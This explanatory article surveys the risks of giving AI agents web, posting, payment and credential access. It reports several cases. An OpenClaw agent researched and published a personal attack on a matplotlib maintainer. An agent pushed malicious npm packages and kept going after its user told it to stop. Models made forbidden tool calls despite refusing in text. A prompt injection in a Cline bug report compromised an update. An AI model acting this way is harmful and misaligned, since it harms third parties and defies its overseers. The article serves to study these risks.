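# Giving AI agents internet access and posting rights: what can go wrong and how access is limited

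## What does it mean to give an AI agent access to the internet?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, sees the result and continues until it stops or someone stops it. It acts through tools, which are functions that do something outside the model's text, such as loading a web page, sending an email or running a command on a computer. Companies and private users now connect agents to browsers, mailboxes, payment cards and social media accounts so that the agents can book travel, answer customers or maintain software without a person involved at every step. Through these connections, an agent's mistakes can also affect third parties, meaning people and organisations that are neither its user nor its developer and never agreed to deal with it.

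"Internet access" covers many different arrangements. One agent may only search and read, while another may post under its owner's name, spend money and run code on rented computers. The harm an agent could do depends on both the model and what its owner has connected it to, and the owner can change those connections quickly without changing the model.

### One pass of the agent loop

A language model only produces text. An agent can do things on the internet because an ordinary program reads that text and acts on it. A chatbot's output is shown to a person, while an agent's output, as the blog AI Weirdness explains, goes directly to another program, which might open a file or buy a sofa.

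*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a request. Suppose a user asks for a diagram in a project's README, the file that introduces the software. The program first assembles the context, which is all the text the model will read: standing instructions, a list of tools with descriptions, a note on which folders and networks the agent may use, and the user's request. The model then produces either a final answer or a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and specifies what it should do. In this example, the first call tells the shell, a tool that runs commands on the computer, to print the README. The program runs the command, adds the output to the end of the context, and sends the whole context back to the model, which can use the file's contents to request the next step. The loop ends when the model writes a message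 to the user without making another call.

One request can set off hundreds of calls. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when the record grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. Late in a long run, the model therefore works from a summary of its early steps.

The model can only request tool calls, and a separate program carries them out, so that program is the natural place to put a limit. A limit that software enforces there is a permission, while a sentence in the context telling the model to stay off certain sites is an instruction, which works only as far as the model follows it. Codex uses both. Its context describes a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to confine the effects of what the agent runs, and the sandbox itself restricts the commands. According to Bolin, the Codex sandbox covers only the shell, and tools that the user adds from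 elsewhere have to enforce their own limits, so an agent described as running in a sandbox may still have tools that the sandbox does not restrict.

Whatever a tool returns enters the same context as the user's instructions. On the open web, strangers write that text, and some write it to take over the agent, an attack called prompt injection.

### Affordance, capability and propensity

An affordance is an action that an agent's tools, accounts and surroundings make possible, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, if someone gives an agent a browser to compare prices, the agent can also send messages through any comment box or contact form that works without a login. Affordances differ from capabilities, which are what the model could do if it had the right tools, and from propensities, which are what the model tends to do.

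Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, made affordances the centre of a scheme for inspecting AI systems. They work at Apollo Research, an organisation in London that tests such systems for dangerous behaviour, and they found the single word "capability" too coarse. They divide it by asking which affordances the system has:

- Contextual capabilities are what a system can do right now, with the affordances it has. A model that could browse the web, but has no connection, is not contextually capable of browsing.
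- Reachable capabilities also include what it could do with any further affordances it can obtain from where it stands. The paper's example, from the time of GPT-4, is a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse to a calculator.
- Absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any affordances whatever.

Each set contains the one before it. Training enlarges the absolute set, while a new connection enlarges only the other two. An unchanged model that passed a safety test can therefore pose a new risk once someone links it to a bank account. For this reason, Sharkey and colleagues recommend an audit whenever a developer proposes to change a system's affordances, as well as when it trains or releases a model.

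Internet access is an unusual affordance because it leads to so many others. The web gives an agent access to calculators, computers for rent, free accounts and people who answer messages. Sharkey and colleagues describe an extreme case, a thought experiment in which a highly capable system can only talk to researchers through a terminal. Such a system might persuade the researchers to give it internet access. The example assumes great skill at manipulation, but to a lesser degree, any agent that can write to people can bring about more than a list of its tools suggests.

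Propensity is the hardest of these to measure. A single demonstration in any setting proves that a system has a dangerous capability. To show that the system won't use it, testers would need a representative sample of all the settings it might encounter, which Sharkey and colleagues consider much harder. This is a practical reason to work on affordances, because a developer can take away a tool without knowing what the model would have done with it.

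*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar et al., 2024), a survey of open problems, explains that new affordances add risk because they widen the area an agent can affect, magnify the consequences of its failures, and make new kinds of failure possible. A chatbot that gets a fact wrong misleads its reader, but an agent with a mailing list can send the same error to thousands of people, and an agent with access to files can delete them, which a chatbot cannot do. The survey found very little research on how the risk grows as affordances multiply, and the gap remained at the end of 2025. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 security papers from 2023 to 2025 and placed 66 per cent of them under attacks on what an agent reads, against 4.7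 per cent under weaknesses in how it acts, such as misuse of tools. These figures probably overstate the neglect of agents' actions, since an attack on what an agent reads matters mostly because of the action that follows.

European regulators have adopted the same vocabulary. The European Commission (2025) published a Code of Practice for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which lists the ability to use tools as a capability, access to tools as an affordance, and acting without reasonable regard to the law as a propensity. The Code is voluntary, but according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, it calls for providers to look for risks in a model's propensities and affordances as well as in its capabilities. According to guidance from the Commission, tool use can also determine whether a model counts as one with "systemic risk", a class that carries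 extra duties under the EU's AI Act.

### The same model with and without a tool

In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) give a small example of how access to a tool can change a model's behavior. They built a simulated bank whose rules capped any single transfer at $1,000 and forbade getting around the cap, then asked a model to move $2,000. As a chatbot, the model declined and cited the limit. Given the same prompt and rules but a working payment tool, it moved the full sum, breaking the rules.

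Llama 3.1, one of the two models in the experiment, never gave rule-breaking advice in chat. With the tool, it broke the rules or tried to in 12 to 85 per cent of cases, depending on how the researchers framed the request. Some of this difference comes from the experiment's design, because a chatbot that cannot transfer anything cannot exceed a transfer limit. Both models are also old by now. Even so, a model's correct statement of a rule was poor evidence of what it would do once it could act.

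Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) later measured that gap more carefully in *Behavior Beyond Text*. They gave five openly available models the same harmful requests, once in plain chat and again with tools for tasks such as starting a wire transfer or changing a student's grade. Under ordinary prompting, the share of requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call when tools were present ranged from 10 per cent for Command R 7B to 52 per cent for Qwen3-14B. Command R's share was low because it rarely used tools. It called one on only 11 per cent of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. The prompts with tools also named the tool to use, while the chat prompts did not, so wording may account for some of the gap.

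Larger commercial models showed a related fault. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six leading models of early 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with mock tools and requests meant to draw out misbehaviour. In some runs, every model refused the request in its text but still made the forbidden call. There were 219 such cases even when the models had standing instructions to check that each action was authorised. In some runs, software stopped the forbidden calls from going through, but the models attempted them just as often as they did without the block.

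### Reading, writing and holding credentials

The most useful first distinction among an agent's tools is between those that only fetch information and those that can also change something. Read access covers searching, loading pages and opening files, while write access covers posting, sending, buying and deleting. The distinction is not quite exact, because even a search sends text to somebody else's server. An agent that puts its user's medical details into a query has disclosed them without any write access.

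Toolmakers have begun to label tools by what they can do. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a common standard for connecting models to tools, has labels for whether a tool only reads, whether its changes destroy anything, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it interacts with the outside world. If a tool has no labels, the standard treats it as the riskier case on all four counts. But the project's maintainers stress that the labels are only hints. A dishonest supplier can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only, so anyone who needs a guarantee has to get it from network controls or a sandbox. The labels also don't cover the risks of combining tools. A tool that searches a mailbox poses fairly little risk by itself, but much more if the agent also has a tool that can publish what the search finds.

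Most write access on the web requires a credential, meaning a password, key or token that lets its holder act through an account. A credential usually allows more than the task requires. An agent given a mailbox password so that it can summarise the morning's messages can also send mail in the owner's name and delete the archive. Because many sites reset forgotten passwords by email, it can also get into other accounts, which nobody meant to allow. Security engineers have an old rule, called least privilege, that a program should get only the access its task needs, and only for as long as it needs it.

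A sandbox deals with a different part of the problem. If an agent wrecks every file inside one, its operator can restore a copy. AI Weirdness advises allowing only commands that are safe to run and files that are safe to lose, and concludes that an agent that can email real people or post on other people's sites is no longer in a sandbox. The machine running the agent may still be perfectly isolated, but an email affects the person who reads it, who may reply, pay, or hand over a file. Restoring a backup can't undo those actions or give back the time that person lost. The blog's author experienced a minor case, receiving six emails from one agent within a minute.

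### From a restricted browser to agents that run for days

OpenAI's WebGPT, an early system that let a language model use the live web, had almost no write access. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a version of GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-based browser. The model could search Bing, follow a link, find or quote a passage, scroll, go back, or finish. The software ignored anything else it wrote, so it could not fill in a form.

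Nakano and colleagues explained that if WebGPT had been able to fill in web forms, it could have edited Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer. If the model had stumbled on this trick, even without a human demonstration, reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns a high score, would probably have made it a habit. The team judged the danger very low because WebGPT could only send searches and follow existing links, and was far too weak to gain further access for itself. They added that more capable models should need stronger evidence that web access is safe, even during training, and suggested tripwire tests to catch exploitative behaviour early. Neither reason for judging the danger low applies to a 2026 agent with a mailbox and a payment card.

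The self-directed agents of 2023, of which AutoGPT was the best known, broke a broad goal into steps and pursued them with little supervision. Sharkey and colleagues observed at the time that such systems were still too unreliable to make the most of that freedom. In the live tests for *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (2024), researchers checked every action by hand before it ran, because the agent sometimes proposed harmful ones.

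That kind of supervision has become uncommon in ordinary use. The AI Agent Index (2025), a survey of 30 prominent agents, found that agents built to operate a browser worked at the top two of its five levels of autonomy, where users have little chance to step in midway. It also found that 24 of the 30 had been released or given major new abilities to act in 2024 and 2025. Private users also run open-source agents such as OpenClaw on their own machines and give them standing access to their accounts. One privately run agent kept publishing blog posts for six days before anyone came forward as its operator.

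## Which permissions add most to the harm an agent can do?

The permissions that add most to the harm an agent can do are publishing code that other people install, holding broad credentials and making irreversible payments. Posts and private messages usually do less damage each, but agents send many more of them, and the messages reach third parties directly. Reading web pages adds least, though it can do more than the label "read-only" suggests.

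Some of the criteria for this ranking come from a January 2025 workshop that NIST, the US standards agency, held with about 140 experts. According to NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, the experts suggested sorting an agent's tools by whether anyone can reverse their actions, whether the effects linger and compound, and how easily people can observe them. The table below compares nine permissions by these criteria, and by who bears the harm and how fast it spreads.

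| Permission | New harm | Who bears it | Speed | Undoing it | Tracing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching pages | Private data leaks out in requests | The user | Seconds | Impossible once the data is out | Server logs show a machine, seldom an owner |
| Submitting forms | False bookings, complaints, applications | The organisation that receives them | Minutes | Usually possible if staff notice | Only as good as the details on the form |
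| Posting | Falsehoods, abuse, manipulation | Readers and the people named | Minutes to hours | Deletion leaves copies and changed opinions | Leads to an account, often not to a person |
| Private messages | Deception, harassment, disclosed secrets | Recipients | Seconds | Impossible after reading | Recipients have a copy, outsiders see nothing |
| Opening accounts | False identities, return after a ban | Sites and their members | Minutes per account | Sites can close the accounts they find | Weak |
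| Paying | Lost money | The user, sometimes the payee | Seconds | Often possible with cards, rarely with cryptocurrency | Good with banks, weaker with anonymous wallets |
| Running code | Lost files, outages, attacks on other machines | The user and anyone who installs the code | Seconds locally, hours through an update | Backups help if the damage stays local | Good, unless the code alters the logs |
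| Holding credentials | Impersonation and whatever else the account allows | The owner and the owner's contacts | Immediate | New keys stop further use but recall nothing | Poor, because the activity looks like the owner's |
| Scheduling itself, starting copies | More of every harm above | Everyone above | Grows with each copy | Requires finding every copy | Harder with each copy |

Developers are moving towards riskier permissions. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) tracked 177,436 tools that developers published for the Model Context Protocol between November 2024 and February 2026. Tools that change something, such as by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27 to 65 per cent of downloads. Some people may have downloaded a tool only to try it out, so the figures are better evidence of developers' interest than of daily use.

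### Fetching pages and submitting forms

Loading a page can disclose private data, just as a search can. A web address can hold extra text after a question mark, such as a customer number, and the server usually records the whole address, even if it returns a blank page. In *Taming OpenClaw*, a security analysis of the open-source agent, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that attackers can extract confidential data through such requests.

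Fetching a page can also trigger an action. Under web standards, a fetch should change nothing of consequence on the server, but many sites use ordinary links for actions such as confirming an account, accepting a meeting or unsubscribing a reader. An agent that opens every link in a mailbox to see where it leads will trigger some of these actions. The risk is greater when the user has logged in, because the browser sends proof of the login with each request and the site treats the agent as the user.

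Letting an agent submit forms allows more harm, and WebGPT's developers had ruled it out. This one permission covers many different actions. The same "submit" button can send a restaurant booking, a complaint about a named employee or an application for an account, and software that detects only the button can't easily tell these apart. Staff can cancel a false booking, but they have to spot it first.

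### What undisclosed posting can do

The best-known evidence about posting comes from r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users. People there post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to replies that change their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies without telling the forum. Their software was hardly an agent, since it followed a fixed sequence and could only reply. The experiment therefore tested the posting permission almost by itself.

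*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' summary, describes how the software randomly assigned each new post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, another model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. In the third, a model trained on earlier delta-winning comments wrote in the forum's style. The software drafted 16 replies to each post, had a language model pick the best in a knockout tournament, and posted the winner after at least ten minutes.

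The researchers replied to 1,061 posts and excluded those that later disappeared from the forum, which left 478. Personalised AI replies earned a delta 18 per cent of the time, generic ones 17 per cent and forum-style ones 9 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for human replies. The Decoder reports that the researchers posted 1,783 comments in total over the four months. According to the researchers, no user suggested that AI had written the comments.

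Critics doubted the comparison as well as the ethics. Munger's *do not worry about ethical implications* argues that excluding the deleted posts could explain the entire effect, if the replies had been most persuasive on the posts that survived. This seems too strong, because even if none of the 583 missing posts had produced a delta, the overall rate would have been between 4 and 8 per cent, still above the human figure. Munger's more damaging objection is that the experiment controlled for neither truth nor effort. The models could invent a life story to suit the argument and write at a length that few volunteers would match. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* adds that the researchers did not control for other bots, trolls or the way the forum's rewards work. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that AI comments can persuade people when they are allowed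 to contain falsehoods, but poor evidence that AI argues better than a person who makes the same effort and is equally free to make things up.

Profiling the authors made almost no difference, since the gap between 17 and 18 per cent is well within the margin of error. Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*, reports similar evidence from two later, large studies. Chatbots in these studies shifted political views mainly by supplying masses of factual claims, some of them fabricated, and much less by tailoring their arguments. An agent that can post may therefore be persuasive without access to personal data.

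The accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The forum's moderators objected that the researchers had manipulated members without asking them. Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking it and that disclosure would have made the study impossible. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but called the risks minimal.

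404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the university's ethics committee had advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but the advice was not binding. The team also falsely told the model in its profiling prompt that the users had consented. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish. By then the comments had been up for weeks or months, and even after they were removed, readers could not know which of their opinions an invented person had influenced.

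### Messages, accounts and money

A lie in a private message can go unchallenged for longer than one in a public post, because the message usually has one reader instead of an audience that can object to it or report it. Moderators also can't warn others about a message they never see.

Opening accounts does little harm by itself, but it lets one operator pose as many people. Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, claimed 1.5 million registered agents within days. MacCleery (2026) points out in *Surprise! The One Being Ripped Off by Your AI Agent Is You* that a review found only about 17,000 human owners, or roughly 88 accounts per owner. On a site that treats each account as one person, the same ratio would make votes and reviews worthless.

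An agent that can make payments can move money in seconds, and the money may be hard to get back. A card company can often reverse a charge, but a cryptocurrency transfer usually can't be recovered unless the recipient returns it. Stein counted 47 packages of tools that could make payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026, with a trend towards cryptocurrency. Developers are also writing payment protocols to limit what agents may spend. In early 2025, Mitchell and colleagues warned that an agent connected to a bank account could drain it, though they noted that technology companies were then still holding back from agents that buy things unaided.

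### Code and credentials

Running code is the broadest permission, because a program can fetch, post, message or pay wherever the network and the available credentials allow. Stein notes that a narrow tool, such as one that only transfers cryptocurrency, has clear uses and risks, which makes it easier to govern than a browser or a command line. Yet general-purpose tools grew from 41 to 50 per cent of downloads over the period, and nearly all of those downloads were of tools that could act as well as read.

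An agent that can run code can do harm without an attacker. Deng and colleagues describe a case in which OpenClaw received a basic request to diagnose a security issue. It changed the firewall, which controls what traffic may reach a computer, and restarted services until nobody could reach the system. Each step had a plausible reason. An outage like this is a nuisance on a private laptop, but on a server that handles a clinic's appointments it would also affect patients.

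A credential is dangerous even if the agent makes no mistakes, because someone else can steal it. In March 2026, the security news site Krebs on Security (2026) reported a warning from Jamieson O'Reilly, who tests companies' defences by trying to break in, that some OpenClaw owners had let anyone on the internet open their agent's browser control page. A cursory search turned up hundreds of these pages. A stranger who opened one could read the agent's complete configuration file, including every credential it used.

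O'Reilly explained that an intruder could then write to the owner's contacts in the owner's name and download months of private messages and attachments from every connected service. The intruder could also change what the owner saw, for example by hiding messages. O'Reilly's search showed that the pages were open but not how many people had abused them. Abuse would be hard to spot because the data would leave through the agent's usual connections and look like normal traffic. An owner who finds out can cancel the keys, but friends and colleagues can do nothing about their messages that were already downloaded.

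### Schedules and copies

An agent that can schedule its own runs doesn't need a person to start it, so a mistake it makes at midnight may repeat until morning. According to MacCleery, OpenClaw fetches new instructions from the internet every four hours and carries them out without notifying the user. Anyone who gained control of the source of those instructions could redirect many agents within an afternoon.

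Each copy of an agent can do whatever the original can, and it shares the original's faults. Stein warns that because many agents run on the same few models, one bad update could cause failures in many places at once. Large numbers of agents could also flood government websites or emergency phone lines built for human callers, though Stein considers such society-wide harms mostly theoretical so far. The practical problem for an operator is stopping the copies, which means finding each one and cancelling its credentials.

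### How permissions combine

An email account is a riskier permission than it looks, because many sites ask a new user only for an address and a click on a confirmation link. An agent with a mailbox and a browser can register with these sites and publish comments, reviews and, where programmers share software, code. Other people's computers often download and run shared code automatically, as part of a larger program or an update. The mailbox can therefore give the agent a way to run code on strangers' machines, even if the owner only wanted help with email.

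The last step can reach many people quickly, as an attack on the coding assistant Cline showed in early 2026. Cline's developers used an AI agent to sort bug reports, which anyone could file. According to Krebs on Security, an attacker put an instruction to the agent in a report's title and exploited several other flaws to get a malicious package into an official update. The update then installed OpenClaw, with full system access, on thousands of computers without their owners' consent. The agent that read the reports had no access to those computers, but it was part of the process that produced the update.

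Permission to read web pages can also be dangerous in combination with other permissions. The programmer Simon Willison, quoted by Krebs on Security, warns against giving one agent private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally, because an attacker can then trick it into sending the data out. Ordinary web access provides both the untrusted content and a way to send data out, since web requests carry data. A "read-only" browser therefore adds much more risk to an agent that can already open its user's files than to one on an empty machine.

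Removing one permission can stop a whole chain of actions. For example, without a mailbox, the agent in the first case could not confirm most of its registrations.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose an agent takes *n* outward actions, meaning actions that affect something outside its own machine, and gets each one wrong with probability *p*. The chance that it gets all of them right is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one error is:

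1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If an agent makes errors in 0.1 per cent of its actions, the chance of at least one error is about 10 per cent over 100 actions, 63 per cent over 1,000 and 99 per cent over 5,000. To keep that chance to 5 per cent over 1,000 actions, the agent could make only about one error in every 19,500 actions.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, but real errors often aren't. An agent that has misread its instructions will probably repeat the same mistake. For the same average number of errors, this clustering makes flawless runs more common and bad runs worse.

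Errors also differ in how much harm they do. The expected harm from one permission is roughly *n* × *p* × (1 − *r*) × *h*, where *n* is the number of actions, *p* is the error rate, *r* is the share of errors that someone catches or reverses, and *h* is the harm from each error that remains. The next table uses invented figures. Every row has 1,000 actions and an error rate of 0.1 per cent, so each permission produces one error on average.

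| Permission | Share of errors caught or reversed | Cost of each remaining error | Expected cost per 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching pages | 99% | $20 | $0.20 |
| Submitting forms | 80% | $50 | $10 |
| Running code in a sandbox | 99% | $5,000 | $50 |
| Posting | 60% | $200 | $80 |
| Paying by card | 90% | $1,000 | $100 |
| Private messages | 20% | $150 | $120 |
| Paying in cryptocurrency | 5% | $1,000 | $950 |
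| Publishing code that others install | 50% | $100,000 | $50,000 |

Publishing code accounts for about 97 per cent of the total. The two payment rows differ only in how often someone can get the money back, which makes cryptocurrency nine and a half times as costly as the other payment method.

But few agents would publish code 1,000 times. If this one makes 10 releases and sends 5,000 private messages a month, the expected monthly cost is $500 for the releases and $600 for the messages. The messages cause about four $150 mistakes a month, which an operator could notice and pay for. The releases carry a 0.5 per cent chance each month of a $100,000 accident, and much of that cost would fall on the people who installed the code.

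The table has no rows for credentials and schedules because they change the numbers in the other rows. A broad credential raises the cost of each error, while running the agent on a schedule or in several copies raises the number of actions. If ten copies of this agent make errors independently, the monthly chance of a $100,000 accident rises to about 5 per cent.

### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

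Some researchers would limit agents by their autonomy instead of by particular permissions. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face rank systems on five levels by how much control people have handed over. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. Further up, the model chooses between paths through the program, then fills in the details of tool calls, then decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. The researchers call a system fully autonomous if it can do this "beyond predefined constraints", and they think nobody should build one.

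Mitchell and colleagues base their case on a review of how 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety, fare as autonomy rises. Some benefits grow, such as how much help a user gets, but so do the risks to privacy, safety and security, and they found no clear benefit from full autonomy that would justify those risks. Up to the fourth level, developers control which code the agent can use, so they can, for instance, block it from contacting third parties. An agent that writes its own code can create breaches that developers did not foresee. Steps that look safe one by one can also add up to harm, as they did in the firewall case. Mitchell and colleagues cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems.

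Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, but they define a fully autonomous system as one that develops its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight. A coding agent that writes and runs programs all day towards a goal its user set would not meet this definition, though it might meet Hugging Face's.

Arguably, harm depends more on what an agent can reach than on how independently it works. Stein separates the two, since autonomy comes from how people configure an agent, while its tools determine which actions it can take. NIST likewise sorts agents by their write access and by whether they work in trusted surroundings. An agent that writes its own code is at the top of the Hugging Face scale, but it can damage very little in a sealed sandbox with no network or credentials. The Zurich software would rank near the bottom,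 and a researcher reviewed every comment, though Munger found that the study plan allowed the review to happen shortly after publication. The software still deceived people for four months. Human control did not protect the forum because the people in control wanted the comments to appear.

Mitchell and colleagues can answer that their definition already exempts the sandboxed agent, since it stays within constraints that someone set beforehand. If so, both sides could accept an agent that writes code within enforced limits, and they disagree mainly about how far to trust those limits on the open internet. The warning about unforeseen breaches is serious there, because an agent that can program may build a tool that its owner deliberately left out. If it also has a command line, a mailbox and an open connection, nobody can list in advance everything it could do.

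## What have privately run agents done in public?

Privately run agents have published a personal attack on a volunteer programmer, sent hundreds of unwanted emails and changed records in ways they could not undo. In the best-documented cases, the people running the agents had connected them to real accounts, given them broad goals and stopped checking what they sent. Most of the evidence comes from the people who ran the agents or the people the agents bothered, so it is often hard to tell how much of an agent's behavior a person directed.

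### How OpenClaw works

OpenClaw, the software behind several of these cases, is a free program that turns a language model into an agent on the user's own computer. It appeared in November 2025 and spread quickly in early 2026. The user chooses a commercial or open model and gives the agent instructions through messaging apps. The agent can use the computer's command line and files, and any accounts the user connects.

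A language model starts each session with no record of the last one, so OpenClaw stores the agent's memory in text files that the agent reads when it starts and edits as it works. One of these files, SOUL.md, describes the agent's personality, and its default text includes an invitation for the agent to rewrite it. The agent can also set reminders that wake it at fixed times, so it may work for days without a message from its owner.

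Part of the appeal of privately run agents is their independence. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the programmer Scott Shambaugh describes people who start an agent and come back a week later to see what it has been doing. He also points out that no company can switch these agents off, because the software that runs them is already on hundreds of thousands of personal computers and works with many different models.

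### The matplotlib case

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun proposed a code change to matplotlib, a library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Shambaugh is one of the volunteers who maintain matplotlib, which has about 130 million downloads a month.

The agent's change addressed a task that the maintainers had reserved for beginners. Shambaugh had found a possible speed improvement, measured it and written up the solution so that a newcomer could learn how to contribute, although making the change himself would have been faster. Matplotlib also required a person who understood the code to take responsibility for every contribution, because coding agents had brought a surge of poor submissions. Shambaugh closed the agent's pull request, citing what the agent's own website disclosed, as Mossdorf reports in *WTF*.

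The agent replied in the project's public discussion with a link to a new blog post, according to Willison (2026). The post was about 1,100 words long and named Shambaugh in its title. To write it, the agent had gone through his past contributions and searched the web for personal information. The post accused him of hypocrisy, insecurity and prejudice against AI, and presented invented details as fact. In a second post, the agent listed what it had learned from the dispute, including that research can be a weapon and that it should fight back. It later apologised, but left the attack online and kept sending code to other projects.

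Shambaugh was unusually well placed to respond because he had been following OpenClaw and knew at once that the author was an agent and not an obsessive stranger. He spent hours that day drafting a reply. Even so, his impression was that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its blog. He did not survey the comments, but his estimate fits the results of the Reddit experiment.

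The technology site Ars Technica then covered the story and attributed quotations to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. It withdrew the article and admitted the error. The maintainers concluded that the speed improvement was too fragile to be worthwhile, so they would not have accepted the code from anyone.

### The operator's account

Six days after the attack, the agent's operator came forward in an anonymous statement, which Shambaugh reprints. The operator described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran in a sandbox with its own accounts, which kept the operator's personal data from leaking. This did not protect Shambaugh, because the agent's accounts included a public blog and a profile on GitHub, where matplotlib's developers work.

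The operator had told the agent to find bugs, fix them and submit the fixes. The operator also told it to set its own reminders to check replies and find new projects, and to blog often so that the operator could read the blog instead of receiving messages. The operator supervised the agent through replies of five to ten words. When the agent mentioned a comment on its code, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand and, when the agent reported the angry reaction, told it only to act more professionally.

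The operator also released the agent's SOUL.md, which described the agent as a "scientific programming God". The file instructed it to have strong opinions, stand its ground when it was right, not let humans or other AIs intimidate it, and champion free speech. The section headed "The Only Real Rule" told it not to be an asshole or leak private information, and permitted everything else.

The file contained no instruction to attack anyone and none of the elaborate tricks that people use to make a model ignore its safety training. Shambaugh finds the absence of such tricks the most remarkable thing about the file. But an agent that reads such a file at the start of every session has been given a character who treats opposition as something to fight. The operator had also asked the agent to write publicly about its dealings on GitHub, so its instructions covered publishing a post about the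 rejection, but not the personal attack.

### How much did the agent do on its own?

Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without its operator's direction or approval, a 20 per cent chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a person was pretending to be an agent.

There is good evidence against the last of these. Shambaugh and a reader reconstructed the agent's activity on GitHub and found that it had acted at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. The attack appeared eight hours in. The agent researched and wrote its long posts faster than a person could have, and their style differed from the operator's, even in the kind of apostrophe they used. Software almost certainly wrote and uploaded the text.

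It is harder to establish whether anyone asked for the attack. The operator could message the agent throughout the 59 hours, and a one-line request for an angry reply would have left the same public traces. Some evidence against such a request is that the agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd if the operator wanted to cause trouble. The only other evidence is the word of an anonymous person who had a reason to play down their own part, waited six days and could have made up the SOUL.md. Somebody also created a cryptocurrency named after the agent within two hours of the story spreading, though Shambaugh suspects unconnected opportunists.

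His 75 per cent seems reasonable, but people retelling the story can easily leave out the uncertainty. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), a study from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, treats the released instructions as showing that the operator had not set the agent up to behave this way, but those instructions come from the same anonymous operator.

It is also unclear who wrote the lines that encouraged a fight. Some contain spelling mistakes that look human, while others read like AI text. The operator did not know when the lines about standing firm and free speech were added to the file. The operator said the agent had spent time early on at Moltbook, the forum for agents, where it may have picked up ideas. Shambaugh's best guess is that the operator wrote some of the file, the agent added to it, and nobody paid much attention to the result.

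He argues that exactly how much the operator and the agent each contributed matters little to the rest of the world, because either a person can now order a researched personal attack cheaply and with little risk of discovery, or an agent can produce one unasked. The difference matters considerably for prevention, though. If the software had held the post as a draft for approval, a careless operator might have stopped it, but one who wanted to harass somebody would have approved it.

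In a later comment, the agent wrote that an operator can do little to correct an agent except add a note to its instructions. This is wrong, because the operator could have cancelled the agent's accounts or shut it down at any point in those six days. Shambaugh eventually asked for a shutdown, and the agent's GitHub account then became inactive.

### Actions that the agent or its user could not undo

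The attack on Shambaugh drew attention because it looked like revenge. Agents can also harm outsiders while running ordinary errands. In Australia, an agent removed another member from a gym's waiting list and then could not restore them. The stakes were small, but the person who lost their place had no part in the agent's task. The case also shows that an agent with enough access to make a change may not have enough to reverse it.

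Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe a more serious example. An OpenClaw agent suggested making dummy packages for npm, a public registry from which programmers download code, and obtained its user's credentials. It then published malicious packages to the live registry. It continued after the user told it to stop, and the user could not take the packages down because the agent had caused a login problem. The evidence is an email exchange with a security expert, without a transcript of the agent's work.

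Money can be just as hard to recover. In another of their cases, a stranger asked an agent that controlled a cryptocurrency token's reserves for 4 SOL, a modest sum in another cryptocurrency. The message manipulated the agent into sending about $270,000 worth of the token, or 5.2 per cent of the total supply. The price fell by 60 per cent, so token holders who had never dealt with the agent also lost money.

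### The AI Village emails

AI Village is a long-running public experiment by the nonprofit Sage, in which a group of agents pursue goals together. Each has its own computer, internet access and email account, and they share a group chat. Sage is not an ordinary user, but it gave its agents similar freedom. It also publishes their activity, so these episodes are much easier to check than the matplotlib case.

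In autumn 2025, four of the agents, all Claude models, tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists within two weeks. Tekofsky found in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that most of the emails contained false statements. Only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents had made up most of the addresses.

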